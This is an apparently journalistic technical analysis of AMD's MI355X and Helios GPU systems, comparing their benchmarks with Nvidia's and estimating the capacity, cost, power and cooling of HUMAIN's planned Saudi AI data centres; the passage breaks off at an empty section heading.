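The MI355X is a GPU based on AMD's CDNA 4 design. It has 1,024 matrix cores, circuits that multiply grids of numbers, which is most of the work in an AI model. Stacks of fast memory next to the processor hold 288 GB. According to AMD (2025), the processor can read this memory at up to 8 terabytes (TB) per second, so it could read all of it in 36 milliseconds.

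When each parameter takes fewer bits, more parameters fit in memory and the GPU can read them faster. The 4-bit format MXFP4 has only 16 codes, too few to represent numbers finely. To compensate, it gives every block of 32 numbers a common scaling factor, so the same codes can cover a narrow range in one block and a wide range in the next. MXFP6 works the same way with 6 bits and 64 codes. The rounding can still make a model's answers worse, so customers have to check whether it does for their own task.

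AMD lists the MI355X's peak speed in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as 10.1 petaflops, or 10.1 million billion calculations per second. In its white paper on CDNA 4, AMD advertises this as 3.85 times the speed of the previous chip, the MI325X, but it compares 4-bit calculations on the new chip with 8-bit calculations on the old one. At equal precision, the MI355X is not quite twice as fast. MXFP6, a 6-bit format, has the same peak speed as MXFP4 but uses more memory.

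Each GPU uses up to 1,400 watts, and AMD cools it with liquid piped directly to the chip. AMD's (2025) datasheet for the eight-GPU server board lists 2.1 litres a minute per GPU of a water and glycol mixture at 43°C, presumably the inlet temperature. At full power the liquid would leave about 10 degrees warmer. Coolant this warm suits a hot country because it can release its heat to the outside air without refrigeration whenever the air is cooler. On a summer afternoon in Riyadh the air can be hotter than 43°C, and the operator then needs chillers or evaporative cooling.

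The eight GPUs in a server have 2.3 TB of memory between them and can draw 11.2 kilowatts.

### Why memory limits the speed of an answer

A dense model with 400 billion parameters, which uses all of them for every token, takes up 200 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter and fits on one MI355X. It would need two of Nvidia's B200s, which have at most 192 GB each. At 6 bits per parameter, the model would take up 300 GB and no longer fit on one MI355X. This example ignores the scaling factors in MXFP4, which add about 6% to these sizes.

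To write one token, the GPU has to read all 200 GB. At 8 TB per second, that takes 25 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most 40 tokens per second. The chip's computing speed doesn't limit this rate. A dense model needs about two calculations per parameter for each token, so 40 tokens per second would use only 0.3% of the chip's peak 4-bit computing speed.

The GPU can use its idle arithmetic capacity by serving several people at once. At each step, it reads the parameters once and uses them to calculate the next token for everyone in the batch. It also reads a separate cache for each user. The table is based on 1 GB of cache per user. In Llama 3.1 405B, a dense Meta model of about the same size, this holds about 3,900 tokens if the cache uses 8-bit numbers.

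| Users at once | Memory read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 GB | 25 ms | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 220 GB | 27.5 ms | 36 | 727 |
| 80 | 280 GB | 35 ms | 29 | 2,286 |

With 80 users, each one gets an answer 28% more slowly than a single user would, but the chip produces 57 times as much in total. HUMAIN needs that extra output to make the GPU profitable. The chip's memory bandwidth determines how fast it can take each step, and its memory capacity determines how many users it can serve at once. In this example, 80 users' caches nearly fill the 88 GB that the model leaves free.

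Real machines stay well below these ceilings. When AMD launched the chip, it published a comparable test of Llama 3.1 405B at 4 bits on a server of eight MI355X GPUs. With prompts of 32,768 tokens, the server handled 64 requests at once and took 50.6 milliseconds per token, or about 20 tokens per second for each user and 1,265 for the whole server. Reading the parameters and caches would account for only 12 to 21 of those milliseconds, depending on the precision of the cache. The rest presumably went on processing new prompts, exchanging data between the GPUs and running the software.

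AMD's advertised "35x generational leap" in inference comes from this test and depends heavily on the test's conditions. AMD allowed at most 60 milliseconds per token. Within that limit, the older MI300X server, which had to use 8-bit numbers, handled a single request.

### Tests against Nvidia's Blackwell chips

Nvidia sells its Blackwell GPUs in two main forms. The B200 and the newer B300 come in eight-GPU servers, like the MI355X. The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 are racks in which fast links connect 72 GPUs.

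The best-known public comparison is MLPerf Inference, which the industry consortium MLCommons organises. Companies test their own machines under common rules and review one another's results. In the "offline" setting, the machine has all the requests from the start, and only total output counts. In the "server" setting, requests arrive at irregular times and the machine must answer within a time limit. The "interactive" setting has a tighter limit.

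MLCommons published the latest MLPerf round on 16 September 2026 and the previous one on 1 April. AMD's April comparisons appear in StorageReview, a hardware trade site, and in Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark*. For September, *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, gives the rankings but no scores.

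| Round | Model | Nvidia machine | MI355X result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Llama 2 70B | B200, 8 GPUs | Equal offline, 97% in server, ahead in interactive |
| April | Llama 2 70B | B300, 8 GPUs | 92% offline, 93% in server, 104% in interactive |
| April | GPT-OSS-120B | B300 | 91% and 82% in two settings |
| September | Llama 2 70B | GB200 | Ahead |
| September | GPT-OSS-120B | GB300, 8 and 72 GPUs | Behind |
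| September | DeepSeek-R1 | GB200 and GB300, 288 GPUs | First in total output, but with 512 GPUs |

AMD does best on the oldest model, Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. At 4 bits each, its 70 billion parameters take up 35 GB, so every GPU can run its own copy. This also makes it easy to add machines. Eight GPUs produced 100,282 tokens per second in the server setting, and 87 produced just over a million, at least 92% of what perfect scaling would give. Each machine holds eight GPUs, but the total was not a multiple of eight because some GPUs in the test cluster were unhealthy (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result*).

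GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 are closer to what customers run today. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion parameters, according to MLCommons (2026), but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the GPUs therefore read about 2.6 GB to generate a token for a single user, compared with 200 GB in the dense example. This advantage shrinks with many users, because their tokens use different experts and the GPUs have to read most of the model. If the experts are spread over many GPUs, the tokens' data also has to travel to them and back, so the links between the GPUs matter much more.

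The DeepSeek-R1 result shows that 512 MI355X GPUs can work together on a demanding model, but it is weak evidence of how fast each chip is. The AMD cluster had 78% more GPUs than Nvidia's largest, so it could have won with 57% of Nvidia's output per GPU. In April, as StorageReview reported, Nvidia's 288 GPUs produced 2.49 million tokens per second offline, or about 8,660 each. A cluster of 512 could beat that total with 4,880 each. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* gives a size for only one multi-server entry, which ran GPT-OSS-120B on 72 GPUs, so the 512-GPU entry may have come from one of AMD's partners.

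Companies also choose which tests to enter, so The Decoder, an AI news site, called the April results only partially comparable. AMD compared single servers, while Nvidia highlighted DeepSeek-R1 and systems of up to 288 GPUs. Nvidia was the only company to enter all the newly added tests.

SemiAnalysis runs its benchmark itself, which makes it more independent than MLPerf, although engineers from both chipmakers help tune the software and Nvidia lent SemiAnalysis machines. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 with prefill and decode on separate GPUs. At 8 bits, with both chips using SGLang, the MI355X was about level with the B200, slightly ahead at medium response speeds and slightly behind at the fastest and slowest. On a single server at 8 bits, AMD delivered more output per dollar of total cost than Nvidia with the same software.

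At 4-bit precision, the AMD chips performed well behind Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues tested them with multi-token prediction, a technique in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. With prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, the MI355X needed this technique to slightly outperform a B200 running without it. When the B200 ran Nvidia's serving software, TensorRT-LLM, the MI355X with the technique matched the B200 without it only at about 60 to 120 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's chips also used less energy per token in every test, which matters to an operator whose growth is limited by its power supply.

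Patel and colleagues blame AMD's software for the gap at 4 bits. The optimisations worked individually but badly in combination. For example, splitting prefill from decode should have made the MI355X faster, but at 4 bits and high response speeds the split setup was slower than a single server. AMD can fix software faults after the chips are installed. Its updates between December 2025 and January 2026 nearly doubled the MI355X's 4-bit output on DeepSeek-R1.

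AMD objected to how Nvidia used the SemiAnalysis data at its conference in March. In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026), AMD argued that Nvidia had compared different operating modes, and that in the same mode the MI355X often matched or beat the GB300 rack. It is fair to ask for the same mode, but Patel and colleagues also compared AMD with the B200 that way and still found a large gap at 4 bits, in the combination they describe as standard at the leading AI labs.

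Customers' needs have also changed since February. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced SemiAnalysis's next benchmark, *AgentX*, in August because AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, now account for most production inference. The benchmark uses coding sessions with up to a million tokens of context, and in more than 95% of cases the machine can reuse cache from earlier steps if it has kept it. In Llama 3.1 405B, a million tokens of cache would take 258 GB, nearly all the memory of an MI355X. Newer models compress the cache, but a chip with plenty of memory should still have an advantage in running agents if its software can use that memory.

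HUMAIN also offers its cluster for training, but there is less evidence for the MI355X in this use. AMD reported that in the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training, the chip came within 5% of the B200 on one language-model test and within 6% on another. The two tests, adapting Llama 2 70B and training a model with 8 billion parameters, were both modest jobs. The largest entry with AMD chips used 512 of the older MI300X. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported that Nvidia won every test in the November round and was the only entrant with results in all of them.

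None of these tests used HUMAIN's machines. A customer who rents a whole server could repeat AMD's MLPerf tests on it, because AMD publishes the software and instructions. A somewhat slower chip may still be the better choice if it rents for less.

### ROCm and the cost of leaving CUDA

ROCm is the software layer between an AI program and AMD's GPUs. It includes the driver that controls the chip, compilers that turn code into the chip's instructions, and libraries of ready-made routines for multiplying matrices and moving data between GPUs. Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, has been available since 2007, and a generation of AI programmers has learned on it.

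How much work a move takes depends on what the customer rents. The bank in the example sends text to a finished model and gets text back, so it doesn't work with ROCm directly and has almost nothing to convert. A company that rents GPUs to run its own model usually writes it in PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework. PyTorch also runs on ROCm and keeps the word "cuda" in its commands there, so many programs need no changes.

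Switching from Nvidia to AMD is most expensive for companies that have written their own low-level GPU routines. AMD offers HIP, a programming language very similar to CUDA, and tools that translate most CUDA code automatically, but the translated code may run slowly. For instance, Nvidia's GPUs process threads in groups of 32 and AMD's Instinct GPUs in groups of 64, so programmers have to rework routines tuned for the smaller groups. Customers also have to replace Nvidia-only software such as TensorRT-LLM and check that the model's answers are still as good.

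To see which cost matters most, suppose a company spends $1 million a year on Nvidia GPUs and HUMAIN charges 30% less per GPU-hour, the cost advantage that Amin and Su promised in 2025. Suppose also that converting the software takes one engineer six months, at $15,000 a month.

| Speed on AMD, relative to Nvidia | Yearly rent for the same work | First-year saving after $90,000 of conversion |
|---|---|---|
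| 100% | $700,000 | $210,000 |
| 80% | $875,000 | $35,000 |
| 70% | $1,000,000 | A loss of $90,000 |

The engineer's salary is a one-off cost, but the company pays for slower software every year. If the software runs at 70% of Nvidia's speed, the slowdown cancels the whole discount. The company should therefore test its own model on a few rented GPUs before converting everything.

In February, Patel and colleagues found that recent official versions of vLLM failed with errors on the MI355X, so they tested GPT-OSS-120B with a special AMD build from the previous September. AMD was by then moving its improvements from such private builds into the official programs. This lets customers install the standard version and get fixes from everyone who works on it. The problem may have been solved by the time HUMAIN's customers arrived half a year later.

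AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN call their platform "open", which here refers to its software, models and network. AMD publishes the source code of ROCm, so customers can inspect it, change it and fix bugs without waiting for AMD. Programs written in HIP can also run on Nvidia's chips, so customers can leave AMD more easily than Nvidia. Customers can choose models with freely available parameters, and Cisco's network uses Ethernet, a standard that many manufacturers support. AMD's GPUs and Cisco's Silicon One chips are still proprietary. The joint venture has also named AMD and Cisco its exclusive technology partners, so it gains less freedom from this openness than its customers do.

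### Moving data between the GPUs

Each MI355X has seven links of 144 GB per second, one to each of the other GPUs in its server, for a total of about 1 TB per second. If AMD's figure counts traffic in both directions, as is usual for such links, each GPU can send about 500 GB per second in total to the other GPUs.

These links allow eight GPUs to share one model. If each holds an eighth of the 400-billion-parameter model, they can read it at a combined 64 TB per second, which raises the maximum speed for a single user from 40 to 320 tokens per second. But the GPUs have to combine their partial results about twice in every layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so each token requires about 250 exchanges. At 320 tokens per second, each exchange and the calculations before it would have to finish within about 12 microseconds. Operators therefore try to keep this traffic inside the server.

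The MI355X is at a disadvantage because its servers join only eight GPUs. Patel and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 servers with its GB200 racks, which use closely related chips but join 72 of them. On DeepSeek-R1, at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as much output as one in a B200 server. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage nearly disappeared because the smaller batches fitted within eight GPUs. The eight-GPU limit probably reduces the MI355X's output on large mixture-of-experts models in the same way. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) reports that AMD's next generation also joins 72 GPUs.

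Traffic leaving the server goes through a network card to an optical module, which turns the electrical signal into light, and then along a glass fibre to one of Cisco's N9000 switches. The Silicon One chip in the switch reads each packet's destination and sends it out through the right port. An "800G" link carries 800 gigabits, or 100 GB, per second in each direction. That is a fifth of the rate at which the GPU can send data to neighbouring GPUs and an eightieth of its memory speed. Moving a 1 GB cache from a prefill server to a decode server would take about 10 milliseconds, which a user would not notice.

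Training puts a heavier load on the network. In the simplest method, each GPU works on a different part of the data, and then all of them combine their corrections to the model's parameters before any can start the next step. Suppose a step takes 0.4 seconds of calculation and requires each of 1,000 GPUs to send 10 GB, which takes 0.1 seconds at full speed. If one link is congested and runs at half speed, its transfer takes 0.2 seconds and the other 999 GPUs wait for it. The step then takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5, so a single slow link reduces the whole cluster's output by 17%. Programmers can hide some of the delay by sending the first corrections while the GPUs are still calculating the rest.

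Such congestion can happen even when the network has enough total capacity. An ordinary Ethernet switch assigns each stream of data to one of several paths, using a formula based on the sender's and receiver's addresses. This spreads the load evenly across thousands of small streams, as in an office, but AI training produces a few enormous ones. If eight streams are assigned at random to eight equal paths, the chance that each gets its own path is only about 1 in 400. Usually at least two streams share a path while another path is empty.

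Ethernet networks for AI spread the load more deliberately. A switch can measure how full its paths are and move a stream to an emptier one, or it can spread the packets of one stream over all the paths, and the receiving side then puts them back in order. Switches can also mark packets when their queues start to fill, so that the senders slow down before data is lost. Nvidia's 288-GPU test system used InfiniBand, a rival type of network sold mainly by Nvidia. InfiniBand has long had strong congestion controls. AMD and its partners promise "performance, scale and resilience" from the Cisco network in Saudi Arabia, but they have not published its load-balancing method or any measurements.

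### How large a network the cluster needs

HUMAIN's network layout is not public, so this example is only an illustration. If every switch has 128 ports and each GPU needs one port, a single switch can connect 128 GPUs. To connect more GPUs, the operator builds two layers of switches. The lower switches connect to the GPUs, and the upper switches connect the lower ones to each other.

To avoid a bottleneck, each lower switch must have as much capacity upwards as downwards, so it uses 64 ports for GPUs and 64 for links to the upper layer. An upper switch can reach 128 lower switches, one per port. The largest two-layer network therefore has 128 lower switches with 64 GPUs each:

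128 × 128 / 2 = 8,192 GPUs

It also needs 64 upper switches, which makes 192 in all. With 64-port switches, the same design would reach only 2,048 GPUs.

Such a network could not connect all 13,000 GPUs that HUMAIN expects to deploy in 2026. A third layer would raise the limit to more than 500,000 GPUs, but it would add switches, optical modules and delay. HUMAIN could instead split each 800G port into two 400G ports, giving every switch 256 ports. Two layers could then connect 32,768 GPUs, but each GPU would have half the bandwidth unless it had two connections.

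Another common design uses eight parallel networks. The first GPU of every server connects to the first network, the second GPU to the second, and so on. If all 13,000 GPUs were in one cluster, each network would connect only 1,625 of them, and two layers of switches would be enough. When the first GPU in one server has data for the fifth GPU in another, it first passes the data to the fifth GPU in its own server over the fast internal links.

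HUMAIN may not need to connect all its GPUs at full speed. Su described the installation as an inference cluster, and most inference jobs fit on one server or a few dozen. Separate groups of one or two thousand GPUs would handle those jobs well and cost less to connect, but no customer could then use all 13,000 GPUs for one training run.

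## The next phase: up to 250 MW of MI400 systems from 2027

In August, AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN announced plans for their next installation, which would be several times the size of the live cluster and use a different kind of machine. It would have up to 250 MW of systems with MI400 Series GPUs, EPYC processors and ROCm software, together with Cisco's networking and other equipment. The partners intend to start deploying it through the joint venture in 2027 and expect the first capacity in the second half of that year.

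### What happened to the first 100 MW

In November 2025, AMD and its partners were planning a smaller first phase of 100 MW with MI450 chips, and expected the venture to begin operating in 2026. The August release does not mention the 100 MW. None of the three companies has publicly said whether they postponed that phase, enlarged it or absorbed it into the new plan.

The 250 MW most likely replaces the 100 MW phase. If that phase were still coming separately, the companies would have had good reason to mention it when they announced their progress. They may also count the live cluster as the first phase, although it is smaller and uses an older chip.

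Whether the venture is late depends on what the partners meant by "begin operations". If they meant customers using the machines, it is about 6 to 15 months late. AMD did not ship the new chips in volume until the third quarter of 2026, so the 100 MW could hardly have started running before that autumn, and the new date is between July and December 2027. If they meant only that the venture would exist and start building, there may be no delay. Tareq Amin told Reuters in 2025 that construction of the first stage would take place in 2026, and a building begun that year could well receive its machines in late 2027.

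The chip is probably the same despite its new name. *AAI 2026* (AMD, 2026), the release for AMD's July product launch, describes an order from the AI developer Anthropic as MI455X GPUs. AMD (2026) called the chips in that order the MI450 Series in its second-quarter results. Both names belong to the MI400 Series, which also includes the MI430X, a chip AMD markets for scientific computing and "sovereign AI". HUMAIN could therefore buy a mixture of MI400 chips.

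The next phase will probably use Helios, AMD's rack-sized system. Helios does not appear in the August announcement with HUMAIN, but AMD listed HUMAIN among the system's customers in both July and early August. On 4 August, AMD wrote that these customers were already deploying Helios, which is hard to reconcile with a deployment starting in 2027 unless HUMAIN had a few racks for testing.

### The Helios rack

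Helios combines 72 MI455X GPUs in one rack. The hardware site ServeTheHome reported in *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026) that it had entered production by July 2026. The rack is 120 cm wide, about twice the usual width. It has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and one EPYC CPU, and six switch trays that connect the GPUs to one another.

The table compares it with the eight-GPU server of the live cluster. The figures are maximums from AMD, or calculations from them.

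| | MI355X server | Helios rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs on fast internal links | 8 | 72 |
| Memory per GPU | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 8 TB per second | 23.3 TB per second |
| 4-bit speed per GPU | 10.1 petaflops | About 40 petaflops |
| 6-bit speed per GPU | 10.1 petaflops | About 20 petaflops |
| Link bandwidth per GPU, both directions | About 1 TB per second | 3.6 TB per second |
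| Total GPU memory | 2.3 TB | 31 TB |

How much the MI455X improves on the MI355X depends on the workload. Computing speed at 4 bits rises fourfold and memory bandwidth almost threefold, but memory capacity rises by only half. At 6 bits, the MI455X is about twice as fast, because it runs 6-bit numbers at half its 4-bit speed, while the MI355X runs both at the same speed. A customer whose model loses too much accuracy at 4 bits will therefore gain less from the upgrade.

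For a dense language model with 400 billion parameters at 4 bits each, memory matters most. An MI455X can read the whole model in 8.6 milliseconds, compared with 25 for the MI355X, which raises the limit for a single user from 40 to 116 tokens per second. It also has 232 GB left for users' caches, compared with 88 GB on the MI355X. With 220 users at once and 1 GB of cache each, the MI455X would read 420 GB in 18 milliseconds and produce about 12,200 tokens per second in total. By the same calculation, the MI355X would produce 2,286 with 80 users, so the new chip would produce about five times as much and answer each user almost twice as fast.

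AMD advertises a far larger gain, 34 times the MI355X's token output, based on its own measurements and calculations with the DeepSeek V4 Flash model. None of the chip's specifications has improved by nearly that much. Much of the difference probably comes from settings in which eight linked GPUs perform poorly and 72 do not, so HUMAIN is unlikely to get 34 times the output across its customers' work.

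AMD also claims that its rack will produce up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's competing rack, Vera Rubin NVL72. The comparison is a forecast based on AMD's estimates of both racks' output and a projection of their hourly prices. HUMAIN's customers would see the advantage only if HUMAIN's actual rental prices matched AMD's projection.

### When the rack replaces the server

The live cluster's fast internal links connect only eight GPUs, so larger jobs must also send data over slower links. In Helios, each GPU can reach any of the other 71 through a single switch. This should remove AMD's disadvantage on large mixture-of-experts models, which the eight-GPU limit affects most.

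The larger unit also changes Cisco's role, presumably to connecting the racks to one another, since Helios includes the switches inside each rack. More of the traffic would stay within the racks and off Cisco's network, but that network could still be bigger. AMD allows up to three 800-gigabit links per GPU for traffic between racks. According to ServeTheHome, customers can choose two or three, so a full rack would need 144 or 216 switch ports.

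A fault can also affect more machines when 72 GPUs work as one system. AMD therefore connected each pair of GPUs by several paths through 12 switches. If one link fails, the rack reroutes the data and loses about 3% of its internal bandwidth. It loses about 8% if a whole switch fails and about 17% if a tray of two switches fails. Technicians can replace one of the rack's 24 trays while the others keep running.

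Operators can also divide a rack into isolated groups of trays, which AMD calls virtual pods. If a GPU fails, only the job in its pod has to restart from its last saved state. HUMAIN could also use pods to rent one rack to several customers. AMD designed the rack to work this way, but customers started running Helios only in the second half of 2026, so there is little experience of how often the racks fail in practice.

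A building has to be designed for Helios racks from the start, because each rack can draw up to 246 kW and a single compute tray weighs 77 kg. Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026) puts the rack's power density at roughly 20 times that of an ordinary company rack. Nvidia's GB200 racks, which also hold 72 GPUs, need 132 kW in comparable designs.

AMD and Schneider Electric, a French maker of power and cooling equipment, have published a standard layout for Helios. *10.4 MW Greenfield / 6.2 MW Retrofit* offers one version for new buildings and another, with 40% less capacity, for existing data centres. New buildings would therefore give HUMAIN more capacity, but it would have to wait for them.

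The layout is divided into 10.4 MW blocks, and 24 of them would total about 250 MW. The partners could bring just one block of about 3,000 GPUs online in late 2027 and truthfully report that capacity had started to arrive.

### Whether AMD can supply the racks

AMD's production is further along than the Saudi plan. AMD announced in July that Helios was in production, and when it reported results in August, chief executive Lisa Su said output was beginning to increase. By the third-quarter results on 3 November, AMD was shipping MI455X chips in volume. Kovar reports that the first customers had racks online and that HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others were about to start shipping their own systems.

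The Next Web, a technology news site, gave a later schedule, with mass production starting in the second quarter of 2027 and only engineering samples before then. The November results are better evidence because they describe shipments that had already happened and name five large customers running the racks. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Meta had separately confirmed that its first racks were working.

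The chips are therefore unlikely to be too new for HUMAIN to get in late 2027, but it will have to compete with other buyers for them. AMD's customers plan to deploy about 3 GW in 2027. If that total includes the Saudi phase, and the phase reaches its full 250 MW within the year, it would account for about 8%. HUMAIN is a much smaller buyer than OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic (Anthropic has agreed to up to 2 GW), but it has the advantage that AMD owns a stake in the venture.

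The supply of memory chips could limit this phase. Between November 2025 and August 2026, AMD added "memory supply" to the risks in its legal notice on the Saudi project. Su told analysts in November 2026 that AMD had secured memory and other key components, and after visiting suppliers in Taiwan she announced a substantial increase in supply for the coming year.

Su also told the analysts that AMD knows which data centres its 2027 GPUs will go to. If those GPUs include the ones for Saudi Arabia, AMD already knows which building will house them, though the partners have not named it. HUMAIN needs a US export licence before the racks can be shipped to Saudi Arabia.

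The Saudi racks may no longer be AMD's newest when they arrive, because the company plans to release the MI500 Series in 2027 and the MI600 Series in 2028. HUMAIN's current cluster similarly went live a month after AMD launched the successor to the chips it uses. Older chips can still earn money if they cost less, but customers who want the fastest hardware may choose another provider. Most of the capacity added between 250 MW and 1 GW would presumably use the later generations.

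### How many GPUs 250 MW could hold

Dividing 250 MW by 246 kW per rack gives 1,016 racks, or about 73,000 GPUs. This is close to a maximum, because it leaves no power for cooling or equipment outside the racks.

If the 250 MW covers the whole facility, the number depends on the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Schneider Electric and AMD say their layout can reach about 1.12 at full load (Tarre, 2026, *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI rack design*). Epoch AI assumes 1.4 for most operators. The lowest estimate in the table uses that figure and adds Epoch AI's 14% allowance for switches and management machines. That allowance is probably too high here, since many of Helios's switches are inside the rack.

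| What the 250 MW covers | Power for the racks | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios racks alone | 250 MW | 1,016 | 73,000 |
| Whole facility, PUE of 1.12 | 223 MW | 907 | 65,000 |
| Whole facility, PUE of 1.4, plus equipment outside the racks | 157 MW | 637 | 46,000 |

A completed phase would hold between 46,000 and 73,000 GPUs, compared with about 18,000 to 29,000 for the original 100 MW. These figures assume maximum power draw, and an operator who plans for typical use can fit somewhat more.

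Even the lowest estimate is three and a half times the 13,000 GPUs that Amin expected HUMAIN to deploy in 2026. Because each new chip is also four times as fast at 4-bit computing, the total 4-bit speed would be about 14 to 22 times as high.

Some of that speed comes from higher power use. A Helios rack needs up to 3.4 kW per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rest of the rack, while an MI355X server needs an estimated 1.8 to 2.1 kW per GPU. Per watt, Helios therefore has a little over twice the 4-bit computing speed of the MI355X server, but only about 1.5 to 1.8 times the memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters more for generating answers, because the chips spend most of that time reading memory.

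### What it might cost

The partners have not published a budget for the 250 MW. A starting point for an estimate is the May 2025 agreement between AMD and HUMAIN, which covers 500 MW for up to $10 billion, or up to $20 million per MW. The table shows the cost at that rate alongside the cost from Epoch AI's model.

| Basis | Per MW | 250 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 agreement | $20 million | $5 billion | $20 billion |
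| Epoch AI, facility power | $30 million | $7.5 billion | $30 billion |
| Epoch AI, IT power | $38 million | $9.5 billion | $38 billion |

The $5 billion figure is rough because AMD and HUMAIN set their budget more than a year before Helios went on sale and never said what it covered.

HUMAIN's construction costs suggest that $5 billion is too low for a complete project. In October 2026 it invited bids for a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh at an estimated $1 billion, or $10 million per MW. At that rate, the buildings for 250 MW would cost $2.5 billion, leaving $2.5 billion for the machines. With 46,000 to 73,000 GPUs, that is $34,000 to $55,000 per GPU, and that amount would also have to cover the CPUs, the cooling inside the racks and Cisco's network.

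AMD does not publish the price of Helios, but in a footnote to its July release it estimated that a smaller product, a server with eight MI350P cards, costs about $327,000, or $41,000 per card. Those cards are from the previous generation and have 144 GB of memory each, a third of the MI455X's. HUMAIN would pay less per unit for thousands of GPUs than for a single server, and the venture may get favourable terms from its shareholders. Even so, a budget of $34,000 to $55,000 for each MI455X and everything around it looks tight.

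Epoch AI's figures are probably closer to the full cost, although they are based mainly on Nvidia systems. The estimate for 1 GW is even less reliable, because the partners would spend most of that money on chips that AMD has not yet released.

### Where the machines could go

HUMAIN has several building projects that could house the new systems:

- Al-Saad, Riyadh. HUMAIN wants a contractor to design and build 100 MW, with an option to expand to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), from a Middle East business magazine, reported the tender on 16 October.
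- The Al-Moammar project. On 26 August, the Saudi contractor Al-Moammar Information Systems announced that HUMAIN had raised its order for a data centre from 50 to 250 MW, to be built in phases, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026).
- Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. HUMAIN and the data centre developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, as MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported on 1 September.
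- Another data centre in Riyadh. An Egyptian and an Indian company won the construction contract together, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). Their joint venture is unrelated to the one with AMD and Cisco.
- A 6 GW campus. HUMAIN has chosen a contractor for its basic infrastructure, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The contractor joins while the design is still in progress, so this project is at an early stage.

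The Al-Saad tender is the easiest to mistake for the AMD project because it is the same size as the first phase of 2025. MEED's summary of the tender does not mention AMD, Cisco or their venture. The timing also fits poorly, because HUMAIN was still seeking a builder in October 2026 and, after choosing one, would have only months to finish a large data centre before the end of 2027. Al-Saad could more easily house a later part of the 250 MW.

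The Al-Moammar project is a better match. It has the right total, it would grow in phases, and HUMAIN awarded the larger contract within a week of the AMD announcement. But neither announcement refers to the other, so the matching figures may be a coincidence. The partners may also divide the machines between several sites.

The plan is very large by Saudi standards. The kingdom's data centres had a total capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures reported in Fortune (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). The full 250 MW would increase that capacity by more than half. The venture would have to add nearly 290 MW a year to go from nothing in mid-2027 to 1 GW at the end of 2030. The whole country added an average of less than 100 MW a year between 2021 and early 2026.

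The next phase is less remarkable by international standards. The largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, is xAI's Colossus 2 in the United States, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. If the partners also count IT power, their next phase would be about a quarter of that size. In 2030 they would reach roughly the capacity Colossus 2 had in 2026, probably over several sites.

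### Electricity and cooling

If the 250 MW covers only the computing equipment, the site would need about 280 MW at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.12, or 350 MW at 1.4. The partners have not named an electricity supplier or announced a grid connection.

In 2025, Amin promised that the venture's first stage would run entirely on renewable energy. The August release does not mention renewable power. The new phase has probably replaced that stage, so it is unclear whether the promise still applies.

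Keeping this promise would be expensive. Suppose a facility uses 250 MW around the clock and buys only solar power. A solar plant in a sunny country produces about a quarter of its peak output on average, so the venture would need about 1,000 MW of panels to match its use over a year. To also run on solar power through a 14-hour winter night, it would need 3,500 megawatt-hours of battery storage, and more panels to charge the batteries on short or dusty days. Wind power would reduce the need for storage.

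Cooling takes up most of the remaining electricity. Each Helios rack needs 385 litres of coolant a minute to carry away up to 245 kW of heat, according to ServeTheHome. The liquid captures roughly 89% of the heat according to AMD, or up to 84% in the companies' layout with Schneider Electric. The other 11% to 16%, or 27 to 39 kW per rack, warms the air in the room. That is as much heat as two or three ordinary racks produce, so HUMAIN would need powerful air conditioning as well as liquid cooling.

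The heat must then leave the building, and Riyadh's summer air is sometimes too warm to absorb it directly. The Schneider Electric layout uses chilled water, which normally requires refrigeration machines. These work in any weather but use the most electricity in summer, when air conditioning already pushes Saudi demand to its peak. It is therefore uncertain whether a Saudi site would achieve the PUE of 1.12. Tarre reports that the companies have so far checked the layout against US standards and plan a version for the IEC standards common elsewhere.

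Cooling by evaporating water uses less electricity. Each litre that evaporates removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing all 250 MW this way would take roughly 9,000 cubic metres of water a day. Saudi Arabia gets much of its drinking water by desalinating seawater. At a typical 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, desalinating that much would need an average of only 1.3 MW. An inland city such as Riyadh also has to pump the water several hundred kilometres from the coast, but a site at Oxagon would be next to the sea.

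### The war and the timetable

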